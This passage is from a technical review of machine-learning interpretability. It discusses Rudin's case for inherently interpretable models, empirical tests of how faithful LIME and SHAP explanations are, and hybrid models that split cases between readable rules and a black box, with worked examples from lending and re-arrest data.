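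The second reason is that interpretable models take more effort to build. Finding the best model under a size limit is usually a harder computing problem than training without one, and someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand, adding, removing and rounding variables, before an algorithm helped. Rudin thinks analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. She admits that many organisations have nobody with the right training.

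The third reason is a belief that black boxes discover hidden patterns. Rudin replies that if a pattern is strong enough to improve a black box's predictions, an interpretable model might find it too. But the interpretable model's form has to be able to express the pattern. For example, a drug might be dangerous only when taken with another drug. An additive model with one curve per feature can't represent that unless the analyst includes a term for the pair, even if the pattern is clear in the data.

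### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin says that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that was completely faithful to what the black box computes would equal the black box, so the explanation alone would be enough. In that case, she says, the original model was interpretable all along. Any explanation of a real black box is therefore inaccurate somewhere.

Rudin's step from "equal" to "interpretable" does not always hold. A random forest and its born-again tree give the same answer in every possible case, but sometimes only the tree is short enough to read. Rudin's practical point still holds, because a bank with such a tree has little reason to keep the forest.

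She also treats matching outputs as enough to make two models equal, which is hard to reconcile with her next point, that an explanation can match a black box almost perfectly while using completely different features. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trace this ambiguity through research on natural language processing. They find that many tests of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Fidelity scores depend on that assumption. It fails for the surrogate that used an applicant's district when the bank's model used income, since the two agreed on everyone in the bank's records.

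An explanation can also be partial and still true. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that the model would approve the loan if they owed $5,000 less and nothing else changed. The bank can check this with a single query, and if the model approves the changed application, the statement is true however complicated the model is. Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations as she defines them, which are separate models meant to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour.

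Rudin also argues that what-if statements (*counterfactual explanations*) aren't enough. Several changes might each get the same applicant a loan, such as owing less or finding a job that pays $500 a week more. The bank doesn't know which would be easier for the applicant, who may only find out by trying. The bank wouldn't know with an interpretable model either, but an applicant who has the whole model can work out every option.

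Another way to reply is to accept that surrogates are false and deny that this makes them useless. Fleisher sets out the objection like this:

1. A surrogate computes a different function from the black box.
2. It matches the black box imperfectly.
3. If both of these are true, it probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So surrogates don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

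Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because successful scientific models would fail the same test. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature, and treats molecules as if they never interacted. They do interact, but people still understand something about gases by learning the law. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours by using a model in which bats meet only in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. These false assumptions leave out complications that would hide how returning favours benefits the bats in the long run.

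Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations, and Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods are idealizations too. LIME replaces a complicated function with a short sum, gives unimportant features a weight of zero, and ignores large changes because an applicant is more likely to make small ones. Fleisher admits that a simple model can just be mistaken, that different methods often pick out different features for the same decision, and that people can manipulate some of these methods. Successful uses may therefore be fairly rare at present.

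Fleisher also makes a point that supports Rudin's argument. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused them because of low income, "it had better be true that this is what drove the decision." A developer looking for faults can learn a lot from an idealized account of the model and check it against the model afterwards, but the applicant usually can't check and is owed the actual reason.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem but is less optimistic about current methods. On one influential account, a good idealization distorts only things that make no difference to the result. The gas law meets this standard at low pressure and high temperature, where interactions between molecules hardly matter, and physicists know when to switch to another law. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution failed to meet it because, to save computing, the model treated nitrogen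 from roads as spreading only five kilometres and nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms. Sullivan finds that leading feature-importance methods (the family that includes LIME and SHAP) and counterfactual explanations are prone to this kind of failure.

### What 90% agreement leaves open

Rudin also argues that a surrogate that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%. If a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, she writes, people can't trust the explanations, and so can't trust the black box either.

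The bank can easily find the applicants for whom the two models' outputs differ, because it has both outputs for everyone. If they differ for 100 of 1,000 applicants, the bank could withhold the surrogate's explanation from those 100. Leaving them without a reason is a real drawback, but it avoids giving them a false one.

The bigger worry is the 900 cases where the outputs match. Rudin's hypothetical surrogate that cites race, when the model uses only age and criminal history, shows why. To put invented and exaggerated numbers on it, suppose the model predicts arrest for 450 of 500 black defendants and 50 of 500 white defendants. A surrogate with the single rule "predict arrest if the person is black" agrees with it on

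450 + 450 = 900

of the 1,000 defendants. Its fidelity is 90%, and the reason it gives is false for all 1,000. A tenth is thus the minimum share of wrong explanations, since a surrogate that gives the opposite answer can't be giving the model's reason, and the true share could be anything up to 100%.

Comparing outputs on these defendants won't reveal the mistake. An investigator needs the list of inputs, which would show that race isn't one of them. If race were on the list, the investigator could change that entry alone, rerun the model and see whether any prediction changes. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistook a surrogate's reasons for the model's own when it analysed COMPAS.

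Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. The rule about race would be informative as a summary because it shows that the model predicts arrest far more often for one group than for the other, which matters whether or not the model uses race.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any approximation loses information and critics can always find a case where an explanation fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of similar cases. A bank might find, for example, that its explanations are reliable for salaried applicants but poor for the self-employed. This would be more useful than a single figure of 90%, provided the bank measured agreement in reasons and not just in outputs. They leave it to the field to work out how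 to measure agreement in reasons.

Jacovi and Goldberg do rule out judging faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because an explanation can be convincing without being faithful. They think such an explanation may be the worst case for a judge who believes that it reflects the model's reasoning. They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine software that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

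They are also wary of Rudin's alternative, because they think a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be tested. Researchers had treated attention, the part of a language network that weights the words in a text, as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on it. A four-line rule list raises much less doubt, because anyone can apply it by hand and confirm that the rules produce the answer. The warning applies more to one of Rudin's own examples, an image classifier that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as a sparrow's head. The classifier does base its prediction on these comparisons, but a neural network calculates the similarity, so a person can see which parts were matched without knowing why they counted as alike.

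### Is it enough for a model to be reliable?

Rudin's argument that distrust of an explanation should extend to the black box has a gap, because analysts can compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes without an explanation.

Some philosophers, several of whom Sullivan cites, conclude that evaluation should focus on reliability. Their best examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they could see that it did. If a black box detects a disease more often than any readable model, insisting on the readable model leaves some patients undiagnosed. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether there is a distinct black-box problem. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning and that people have mistaken one possible solution for the problem itself. For instance, someone worried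 about discrimination could test for it directly.

These arguments challenge the first step of Rudin's case, that people need to know how the model works. They conflict with her conclusion only where the black box is more accurate. If an interpretable model is just as accurate, reliability gives the bank or the hospital no reason to prefer the black box.

Reliability is also hard to establish. Rudin points out that a medical model's accuracy can drop substantially when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment. A test on images from the old machines would not have predicted the drop, but a person who could read the model might have noticed that it depended on the machine. A lender may also wait years to learn whether its predictions were right. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote therefore treats opacity in medical models as a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model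 works beyond the data it learned from or to help clinicians and models decide well together.

It may also matter whether a person or the system makes the final decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

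A final objection is that people are black boxes too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer can always give a reason for turning someone down, but that reason may only rationalise a hunch. If society accepts such reasons from loan officers and judges, it seems inconsistent to demand more from software.

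In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that algorithms are as transparent as people, but denies that both should therefore be held to the same standard. Hill argues that human thinking is opaque in fairly uniform ways that people have had a long time to get used to. Algorithms differ from one another, change quickly and learn from very different data, so they can go wrong in unfamiliar ways. For example, Hill expects people to go on being racist in predictable ways, whereas an algorithm may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, and specify two kinds of situation in which they think algorithms should meet the higher one.

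Rudin's argument doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because she compares two models rather than a model and a person. A bank can sometimes replace a black-box model with an equally good one whose reasoning anybody can inspect, which a court can't do with a judge. When the bank can do this, the opacity of loan officers is no reason to keep the black box.

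## How faithful are surrogate explanations in practice?

Rudin's claim that explanations misrepresent black boxes is partly empirical, but it is hard to test because usually nobody knows a black box's true reasons. Researchers get around this in several ways:

- They explain a model simple enough to read, so that they know the right answer.
- They remove the features that an explanation names and see whether the prediction changes.
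- They repeat the explanation with fresh random samples, or after retraining the model.
- They run several explanation methods on the same prediction and compare the results.

Only the first of these compares an explanation with the truth. A method can give the same wrong answer every time, and two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Models whose reasons are known

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they tested it on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features to classify each text. LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of the features that the classifiers used. This shows that LIME can find the right features, but not that it gives them the right weights.

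In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) compared the contributions that explanations assign to features with the true ones. They used additive models, which are sums of separate terms, so each term's true contribution is known exactly. If a term combined two features, they compared its contribution with the sum of the explanation's contributions for those two. Their error measure is 0 if the explained contributions are in the same proportions as the true ones, and 1 if the two sets are unrelated.

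| Data | Additive model built from | LIME error | SHAP error |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | smooth curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | small neural networks | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO (credit) | smooth curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO (credit) | small neural networks | 0.193 | 0.001 |

SHAP's near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the test measured almost exactly what SHAP calculates. In an additive model, a feature's SHAP value is by definition its true contribution minus the average contribution. LIME estimates slopes, which Carmichael and Scheirer had to convert into contributions. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to the model's slopes, but that their size depends on the width of the neighbourhood. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that LIME gives no weight to features that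 an additive model ignores. LIME can therefore identify the right features and still get their contributions badly wrong.

Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 synthetic models. Every method's error grew as the models used more features and more interactions between features. Ordinary neural networks usually have more interactions than these test models, so errors on real black boxes are probably larger.

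Another test treats the explanation as a rule and checks whether the model follows it. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) applied this test to LIME explanations of rule-based models. On FICO credit data, LIME's explanations wrongly implied a positive prediction for 19.78% of the cases that the model classed as negative. The rate was 15.71% on German credit data and 3.33% on a third loan dataset. Explanations taken directly from the models' rules had a rate of zero on all three datasets.

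### Removing features

A real black box has no readable terms to compare an explanation with, so researchers often remove features and measure how the output changes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three standard measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are *sufficiency*, which is how far the model's score falls when the tester keeps only the features named in the explanation, and *comprehensiveness*, which is how far it falls when the tester removes them. A good explanation produces a small fall in the first test and a large fall in the second.

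For example, suppose a model starts with a 10% chance of refusal. Low income, missed payments or both raise it to 80%, and a short credit history adds 10 points. An applicant with all three problems has a 90% chance of refusal. Here are the scores for two possible explanations:

| Explanation | Chance if only this is kept | Chance if only this is removed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
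| Low income | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 0 points |
| Short credit history | 20% | 80% | 70 points | 10 points |

Low income scores higher on sufficiency because it is almost enough for a refusal by itself. The short credit history scores higher on comprehensiveness, because removing the low income changes nothing while the missed payments remain. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that testers have to justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose.

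Removing a feature from tabular data also creates a practical problem. A loan application must have some value for age, so the tester has to substitute one, which may produce an applicant unlike any in the model's training data.

Explanations usually beat chance on tests of this general kind, but they are far from perfect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a rank score on which random explanations get about 0. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on housing data, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine data. In *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026), SHAP and LIME both scored 0.79 on one synthetic dataset, but random explanations scored 0.58.

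The best method also varies between tests. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that LIME had low faithfulness but was the most robust of three methods, and that a common version of SHAP was the least robust. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no method was best in every setting.

### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

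Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. For a neural network trained on seven features from the COMPAS data, they calculated the rank correlation between each pair of methods' orderings of the features. This correlation is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For 10 of the 15 pairs, the correlation was negative for multiple defendants. The rankings generally differed more on German credit data, which has 20 features.

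In a second study, 25 participants saw conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared and one of the gradient methods in 7%. They often said they chose a method because it had better theory, was more recent, or gave an explanation that matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb and about a third had no way to resolve them. Only two suggested measuring fidelity.

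Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that methods need not agree if they calculate different quantities. For instance, when an applicant has exactly average income, SHAP's zero for income and LIME's nonzero coefficient can both be right. The paper recommends first checking that the methods explain the same output, use the same features and compare the case with the same background data. An applicant who receives only a list of "main reasons" can't make these checks.

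*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control agreement between explanation methods when they train the model. This spares them conflicting explanations, but agreement alone doesn't make either explanation faithful.

### A limit on feature attribution

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that methods with two of SHAP's mathematical guarantees can be no better than guessing at what-if questions. The first guarantee is *completeness*, which means that the contributions account for the whole gap between the prediction and the average. The second is *linearity*, which here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the contribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

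A feature's SHAP value doesn't show whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the model's output. Suppose two models use income as their only feature. Both give an applicant who earns 38,000 a 50% chance of approval, and both give an average chance of 40% across the background data. The SHAP value of income is then +10 percentage points in both, even if the output near 38,000 rises with income in the first model and falls in the second. The applicant can't tell from the SHAP value which model the bank has. Such pairs are easy to construct because changing a model's output at distant incomes changes its average without changing its output near the applicant's income.

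The general theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution and must decide which of two behaviours the model has as one feature varies near its current value. Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly accepting the second. In the worst case over the possible models,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 for both, so the user is guaranteed nothing better. The theorem has three conditions:

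- The attribution method is complete and linear. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, both qualify. The theorem doesn't cover LIME.
- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the case, and some of the background data lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that combine either local behaviour with a simple piecewise-linear shape elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this, but linear models don't.

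The theorem does not rule out every use of attributions. They reveal how a linear model behaves, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes in the input. A user who knows something about the model beyond its general type might also do better than chance.

Anyone who can query the model can test whether it uses a feature by changing that feature and checking whether the output changes. If each random change has a 10% chance of revealing that the model uses the feature, 22 tries will reveal it with probability 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%. The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features changed together. In one example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues needed roughly 20,000 queries for 90% sensitivity with no false alarms.

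Worst cases may be rare, so they also tested the methods on ordinary neural networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the explanations to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and the gradient methods sometimes did much better on tabular data but were otherwise no better than chance, and there was no general way to know in advance when they would work.

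This doesn't contradict SHAP's near-perfect score on additive models. That test was about how far each feature had moved the prediction from the average, whereas this one was about what would happen if the feature changed. People easily confuse the two. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying cancer trials who took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

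### Where the surrogate is accurate

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, asks whether a local surrogate is accurate close to the case it explains. The first experiment used a neural network and an artificial dataset with two features. Burger chose 50 points for which the network gave probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51, similar to borderline loan applicants for whom a small change could reverse the decision. Around each point, Burger fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs.

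| Distance from the case | Share of test points | Mean squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 |

The overall figure is an average weighted by the shares in the second column, so it mostly reflects distant points. The disagreement was twice as large close to the case. At the case itself, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average.

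Burger also compares the surrogate *g* with a simple reference *r* that always predicts the average output. If D(g, f) is the mean squared disagreement between *g* and the black box *f*, then

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f).

A skill of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than the constant. The average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 close to the case. This was a hard test, because the points lay on the network's decision boundary and most of the samples were far from them.

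The second experiment tested the artificial cases used to fit surrogates. Burger added random noise to five numerical features of people in a US census dataset, and 72.86% of the resulting cases were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. For the many people with zero for both, symmetric noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 1 − 0.5² = 75% of samples. Noise that preserved the correlations between features produced a similar share of impossible cases (73.20%). Resampling from the 150 most similar real people produced none.

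With six features that didn't include capital gains or losses, LIME's own sampling produced impossible values only 0.21% of the time, so the 73% figure isn't typical of LIME.

In the third experiment, Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people, fitting each surrogate to samples of similar real people. Drawing a new sample changed the top feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling every feature separately, which breaks the links between them, changed it in 20.4%. But the squared disagreement with the forest rose only from 0.00642 to 0.00656. Two surrogates can therefore match the forest almost equally well but give different main reasons, and a fidelity score can't show which reason is right.

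LIME's own sampling gave a different top feature in 90% of cases and produced a worse match, with a disagreement of 0.01718. The cause of these results is unclear because LIME's sampling differed from the other procedures in several ways. Burger also measured the match on data from similar real people, which probably favoured surrogates fitted to such data.

### Retraining and choosing another model

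An explanation can also change because the bank retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report that SHAP rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets when they retrained models with different random seeds. They also prove that this instability can be unavoidable. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely mainly on either. When retraining switches the model from one feature to the other, a faithful ranking must change too, because a fixed ranking would be wrong about one of the models unless it treated the two features as tied.

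One recommendation is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models. This makes the ranking of features more stable, but an applicant's refusal came from one model, and the average may not describe that model.

Explanations can also differ between kinds of model, even when the predictions are the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Tree-based models mostly agreed with one another, but much less with linear models. This doesn't necessarily mean that SHAP is wrong, since models that reach the same prediction in different ways should get different explanations. Two interpretable models can also reach the same decision in different ways, but each model's explanation shows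 how it actually reached that decision.

### Faithful to the network, wrong about the data

A surrogate with high fidelity may be a poor guide to the real world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates *g* to neural networks *f* and measured fidelity as

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

Eshbaugh measured the surrogate's fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Eshbaugh then calculated R² against the true outcomes for the network, the surrogate and an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data.

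The surrogate's fidelity to the network was 0.92 on medical insurance costs. The network scored 0.87 against the real costs, the direct linear model 0.78 and the surrogate only 0.67. The surrogate had the same form as the direct model but predicted costs less accurately because it was trained to match the network.

As with yes-or-no predictions, surrogates with high fidelity can vary widely in accuracy. If the network's outputs vary about as much as the real costs, its typical error is √0.13 ≈ 0.36 standard deviations, and the surrogate typically differs from the network by √0.08 ≈ 0.28. The surrogate's own typical error could be as low as 0.08 if these mostly cancel, or as high as 0.64 if they add up. Its R² could therefore be anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.99.

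Eshbaugh also trained a network on Californian housing data from areas in the middle 80% of incomes. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in this middle range and in the highest tenth. In the middle range, the surrogate's typical error in predicting house values was 0.199 larger than the network's, but in the highest tenth it was 0.086 smaller. The fidelity score therefore did not show that the network had become the worse predictor there. In the lowest tenth, fidelity fell to 0.289.

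Eshbaugh's abstract mentions several cases in which surrogates did worse than direct linear models, but the reported results include only one, the insurance data. Craven and Shavlik's surrogate trees, by contrast, did better than trees trained directly on the labels. An insurer can't use Eshbaugh's surrogate to learn why its network beats a linear model, because the surrogate doesn't reproduce the improvement.

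### Finding faults

Explanations can still help people find faults in a model, as LIME did with the wolf and husky classifier. However, the designers of that demonstration had chosen the training photographs so that the classifier would learn to use the snow in the background. There is less evidence that explanations help people find faults nobody planted.

A developer looking for faults doesn't need every explanation to be right. If LIME highlights the snow in a picture, the developer can edit it out and run the classifier again, and a false lead wastes only a little time. An outside auditor may be unable to run such checks and may have to rely on explanations that the model's owner supplies. Krishna and colleagues note that earlier research has shown that explanations can be manipulated to make a model look fairer than it is.

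Newer surrogates such as HF-LIME match their black boxes more closely than LIME does. Shrestha and colleagues also found that HF-LIME's error varied less from case to case, with a standard deviation of 0.008 for random forests on the wine data, compared with LIME's 0.077. But HF-LIME did worse than the older method LEMON for a neural network on breast cancer data at LIME's default width, with an error of 0.287 compared with 0.228. These tests measured only how well the outputs matched, so they don't show whether HF-LIME is better at identifying what determined the black box's outputs.

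## How do hybrid models divide cases between two models?

A hybrid model uses interpretable rules to decide the cases they cover and leaves the rest to a black box. When the rules decide a case, a bank doesn't have to ask whether an explanation is faithful, because people can read the rules that made the decision. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) compares this to a hospital where a nurse or a junior doctor treats patients with textbook symptoms and sends irregular cases to a specialist.

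Wang prints a hybrid learned from a dataset on heart disease:

1. If the patient is under 35 and has a maximum heart rate of at least 178, predict heart disease.
2. If the patient has a cholesterol level of at least 234, an abnormal thallium scan and at least one major vessel visible on fluoroscopy, predict heart disease.
3. Otherwise, if the patient is over 40 and has chest pain, predict no heart disease.
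4. Otherwise, ask the black box.

The third rule looks odd because it treats chest pain as a good sign, and a doctor who read it would probably ask which patients the data came from. But if a patient of 50 with chest pain meets neither of the first two rules, this rule is the actual reason the hybrid predicts no heart disease, not an approximation of the reason.

Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, call an explanation *sufficient* if everyone it applies to gets the same prediction. Rules fitted after the fact often fail this test. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused them because they earn only 15,000, and then lend to someone who earns 10,000. A hybrid can't do this as long as the rules themselves determine who goes to the black box. Some hybrids instead use a separate gate to choose the model for each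 case. If two applicants meet the same rule, the gate may send one to the rules and the other to the black box, which might decide differently.

The full reason for a decision includes the earlier rules that did not apply, so reasons get longer further down the list. But Frost and colleagues point out that if the bank only has to explain refusals, it can use a list in which every rule is a ground for refusal. The order then makes no difference, and any one rule that applies is a complete reason.

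### Scoring a hybrid

Ferry and colleagues give a general objective for training a rule-based hybrid. The algorithm looks for the rules that minimise

error rate of the whole system + λ × number of rules + β × share of cases left to the black box.

Here λ is the price of a rule and β is the price of leaving cases uncovered. Suppose a black box makes 150 errors on 1,000 cases. Three rules would cover 700 of these cases and make 60 errors on them, where the black box made 56. The black box's other 94 errors are on the remaining 300 cases, so the hybrid makes 60 + 94 = 154. With λ = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the scores are:

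| | Black box alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Penalty for rules | 0 | 3 × 0.01 = 0.030 |
| Penalty for uncovered share | 1 × 0.05 = 0.050 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| Total | 0.200 | 0.199 |

The hybrid scores slightly better than the black box. A β of 0.05 means that the designer would accept five extra errors for every 100 cases that move to the rules, so covering 700 cases offsets 35 errors. The penalty for the three rules is equivalent to 30 errors, and the hybrid makes four more errors than the black box, which leaves it ahead by the equivalent of one error. If β were 0.04, the coverage would offset only 28 errors and the black box would score better. The data can't determine which β is right, so somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable to get four more people's cases wrong in order to give 700 people an exact reason.

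The net increase of four errors can also involve many more than four changed decisions. The rules might correct 20 of the black box's errors and make 24 new ones, in which case 44 people would get a different decision.

### Searching for rules

With 300 candidate rules there are about 10⁹⁰ possible sets, so an algorithm can't score them all. Wang's algorithm, Hybrid Rule Set, starts with no rules, which leaves every case to the black box, and then changes the set a little at a time. At each step it picks one of three aims at random:

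- To make the set simpler, it removes a rule.
- To increase coverage, it adds a rule.
- To reduce errors, it picks a case that the hybrid gets wrong. If a rule made the error, it removes that rule or adds one that overrides it. If the black box made the error, it adds a rule that gives the right answer, since it can't change the black box.

The algorithm keeps every change that improves the score. It also keeps some that make the score worse, though fewer as the search goes on, because otherwise it could get stuck on a set that no single change improves.

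The penalties let the search rule out many rule sets in advance. In the example above, a rule that covers fewer than ten of the 1,000 cases can't offset its own penalty, even if the black box was wrong on all of them. A set of 20 rules adds 0.20 in penalties even if it makes no errors, so once the search has found a hybrid that scores 0.199, it can ignore sets of 20 or more rules.

The algorithm needs only the black box's predictions on the training cases and the true outcomes. Wang and Lin note that two organisations could therefore build a hybrid together without the owner of the black box revealing how it works. But this means the black box's workings can stay secret from the people whose cases the rules don't cover.

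### Two thresholds instead of rules

Wang and Lin also build hybrids from a linear model, which gives each applicant a weighted sum of their features. An ordinary linear model has one threshold. This one has two:

- at or above the upper threshold, predict yes;
- at or below the lower threshold, predict no;
- in between, ask the black box.

A bank might approve applicants with at least 5 points, refuse those with 1 point or fewer, and leave the rest to the black box.

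This form is easier to train because only one threshold matters for each training case. If the black box would approve an applicant, the hybrid refuses them only if they have 1 point or fewer, and if the black box would refuse them, the hybrid approves them only if they have 5 or more. The algorithm minimizes the sum of penalties for being on the wrong side of the relevant threshold, for large or numerous weights, and for the gap between the thresholds. With the usual penalties, this sum is convex, meaning it has no local dips where a search could get stuck, so standard methods can find the minimum without trying random changes.

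The disadvantage is that the gap is measured in points rather than in number of applicants. A four-point gap might contain a tenth of the applicants or most of them, so the analyst has to train the model and then count how many fall inside it.

### One list with many stopping points

Hybrid Rule Set produces one hybrid with one level of coverage, which the designer has chosen through the penalties. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, leave the choice to the user. Their method, Companion Rule List, learns a single ordered list, and the user can stop at any rule and send the remaining cases to the black box. They illustrate it with a list for judging customers' credit:

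| Rules used | Coverage | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
| First rule | 40% | 0.2% |
| First two rules | 70% | 0.3% |
| Whole list | 100% | 2.8% |

Many users would presumably stop after the second rule, because the last 30% of coverage reduces accuracy more than eight times as much as the first 70% does.

The algorithm doesn't know where users will stop, so it tries to make every stopping point good. It plots accuracy against coverage and maximises the area under the line, minus a penalty for each rule:

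area = ½ Σ (Aₘ + Aₘ₋₁)(Tₘ − Tₘ₋₁),

where Tₘ is the coverage of the first *m* rules and Aₘ is the accuracy of the whole system when the user stops there. If the black box in the credit example is 90% accurate and the losses are in percentage points, the area is

0.4 × 0.899 + 0.3 × 0.8975 + 0.3 × 0.8845 ≈ 0.894.

Suppose the rules don't overlap and the rule that lowers accuracy comes first in the list. The complete list makes the same predictions as before, but the area falls to about 0.878 because every stopping point now includes that rule. The objective therefore favours lists that start with the most reliable rules.

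The search starts with three rules and then adds, removes, swaps or replaces rules at random. Pan and colleagues ran it for 50,000 steps. With their settings, the chance of accepting a change that lowers the objective by 0.001 is 37% at the first step and about 0.005% after a thousand steps.

Pan and colleagues intend users to choose between the rules and the black box case by case, which weakens the guarantee that people who meet the same rule get the same answer, explained by that rule. If a loan officer uses the rule for one applicant and the black box for another who meets the same rule, the two may get different answers, and the rule alone no longer explains either answer. A bank can avoid this by applying the same stopping point to every applicant.

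### Guaranteeing a minimum coverage

These random searches don't give enough control to a bank that has promised reasons to at least half its applicants. Ferry and colleagues ran Companion Rule List on re-arrest data with ten random seeds. In half of the runs, a user who wanted at least 50% coverage would have had to accept about 75%, because the list had no stopping point in between. On census data about income, Hybrid Rule Set's coverage jumped from zero to about half when β reached roughly 0.01, and repeated runs with the same settings gave different results.

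Their own method, HybridCORELS, replaces the penalty with a hard limit: it accepts a rule list only if the list covers at least the required share of the training cases. It adapts CORELS, the algorithm behind the four-line rule list for re-arrest, which searches all possible lists and skips those it can prove are not the best. HybridCORELS still includes a tiny penalty for uncovered cases, smaller than the penalty for a single error, to break ties in favour of higher coverage.

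One of the hybrids that it learned from the re-arrest data covers 42.7% of test cases:

1. If the person has no prior offences and is 30 or older, predict no arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person has more than five prior offences and is aged 24 to 30, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has one to three prior offences and is 30 or older, predict no arrest.
4. Otherwise, ask a random forest.

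Anyone can see from this list who gets a readable decision. No rule applies to people under 24, so the random forest decides all their cases. The next section discusses *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, which examines such gaps.

A hard limit can also find hybrids that no penalty would select. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, prove this with constructed datasets, and a simple invented case shows how it happens. Suppose there are three possible systems:

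| Coverage | Error rate | Total with penalty β |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0.15 + β |
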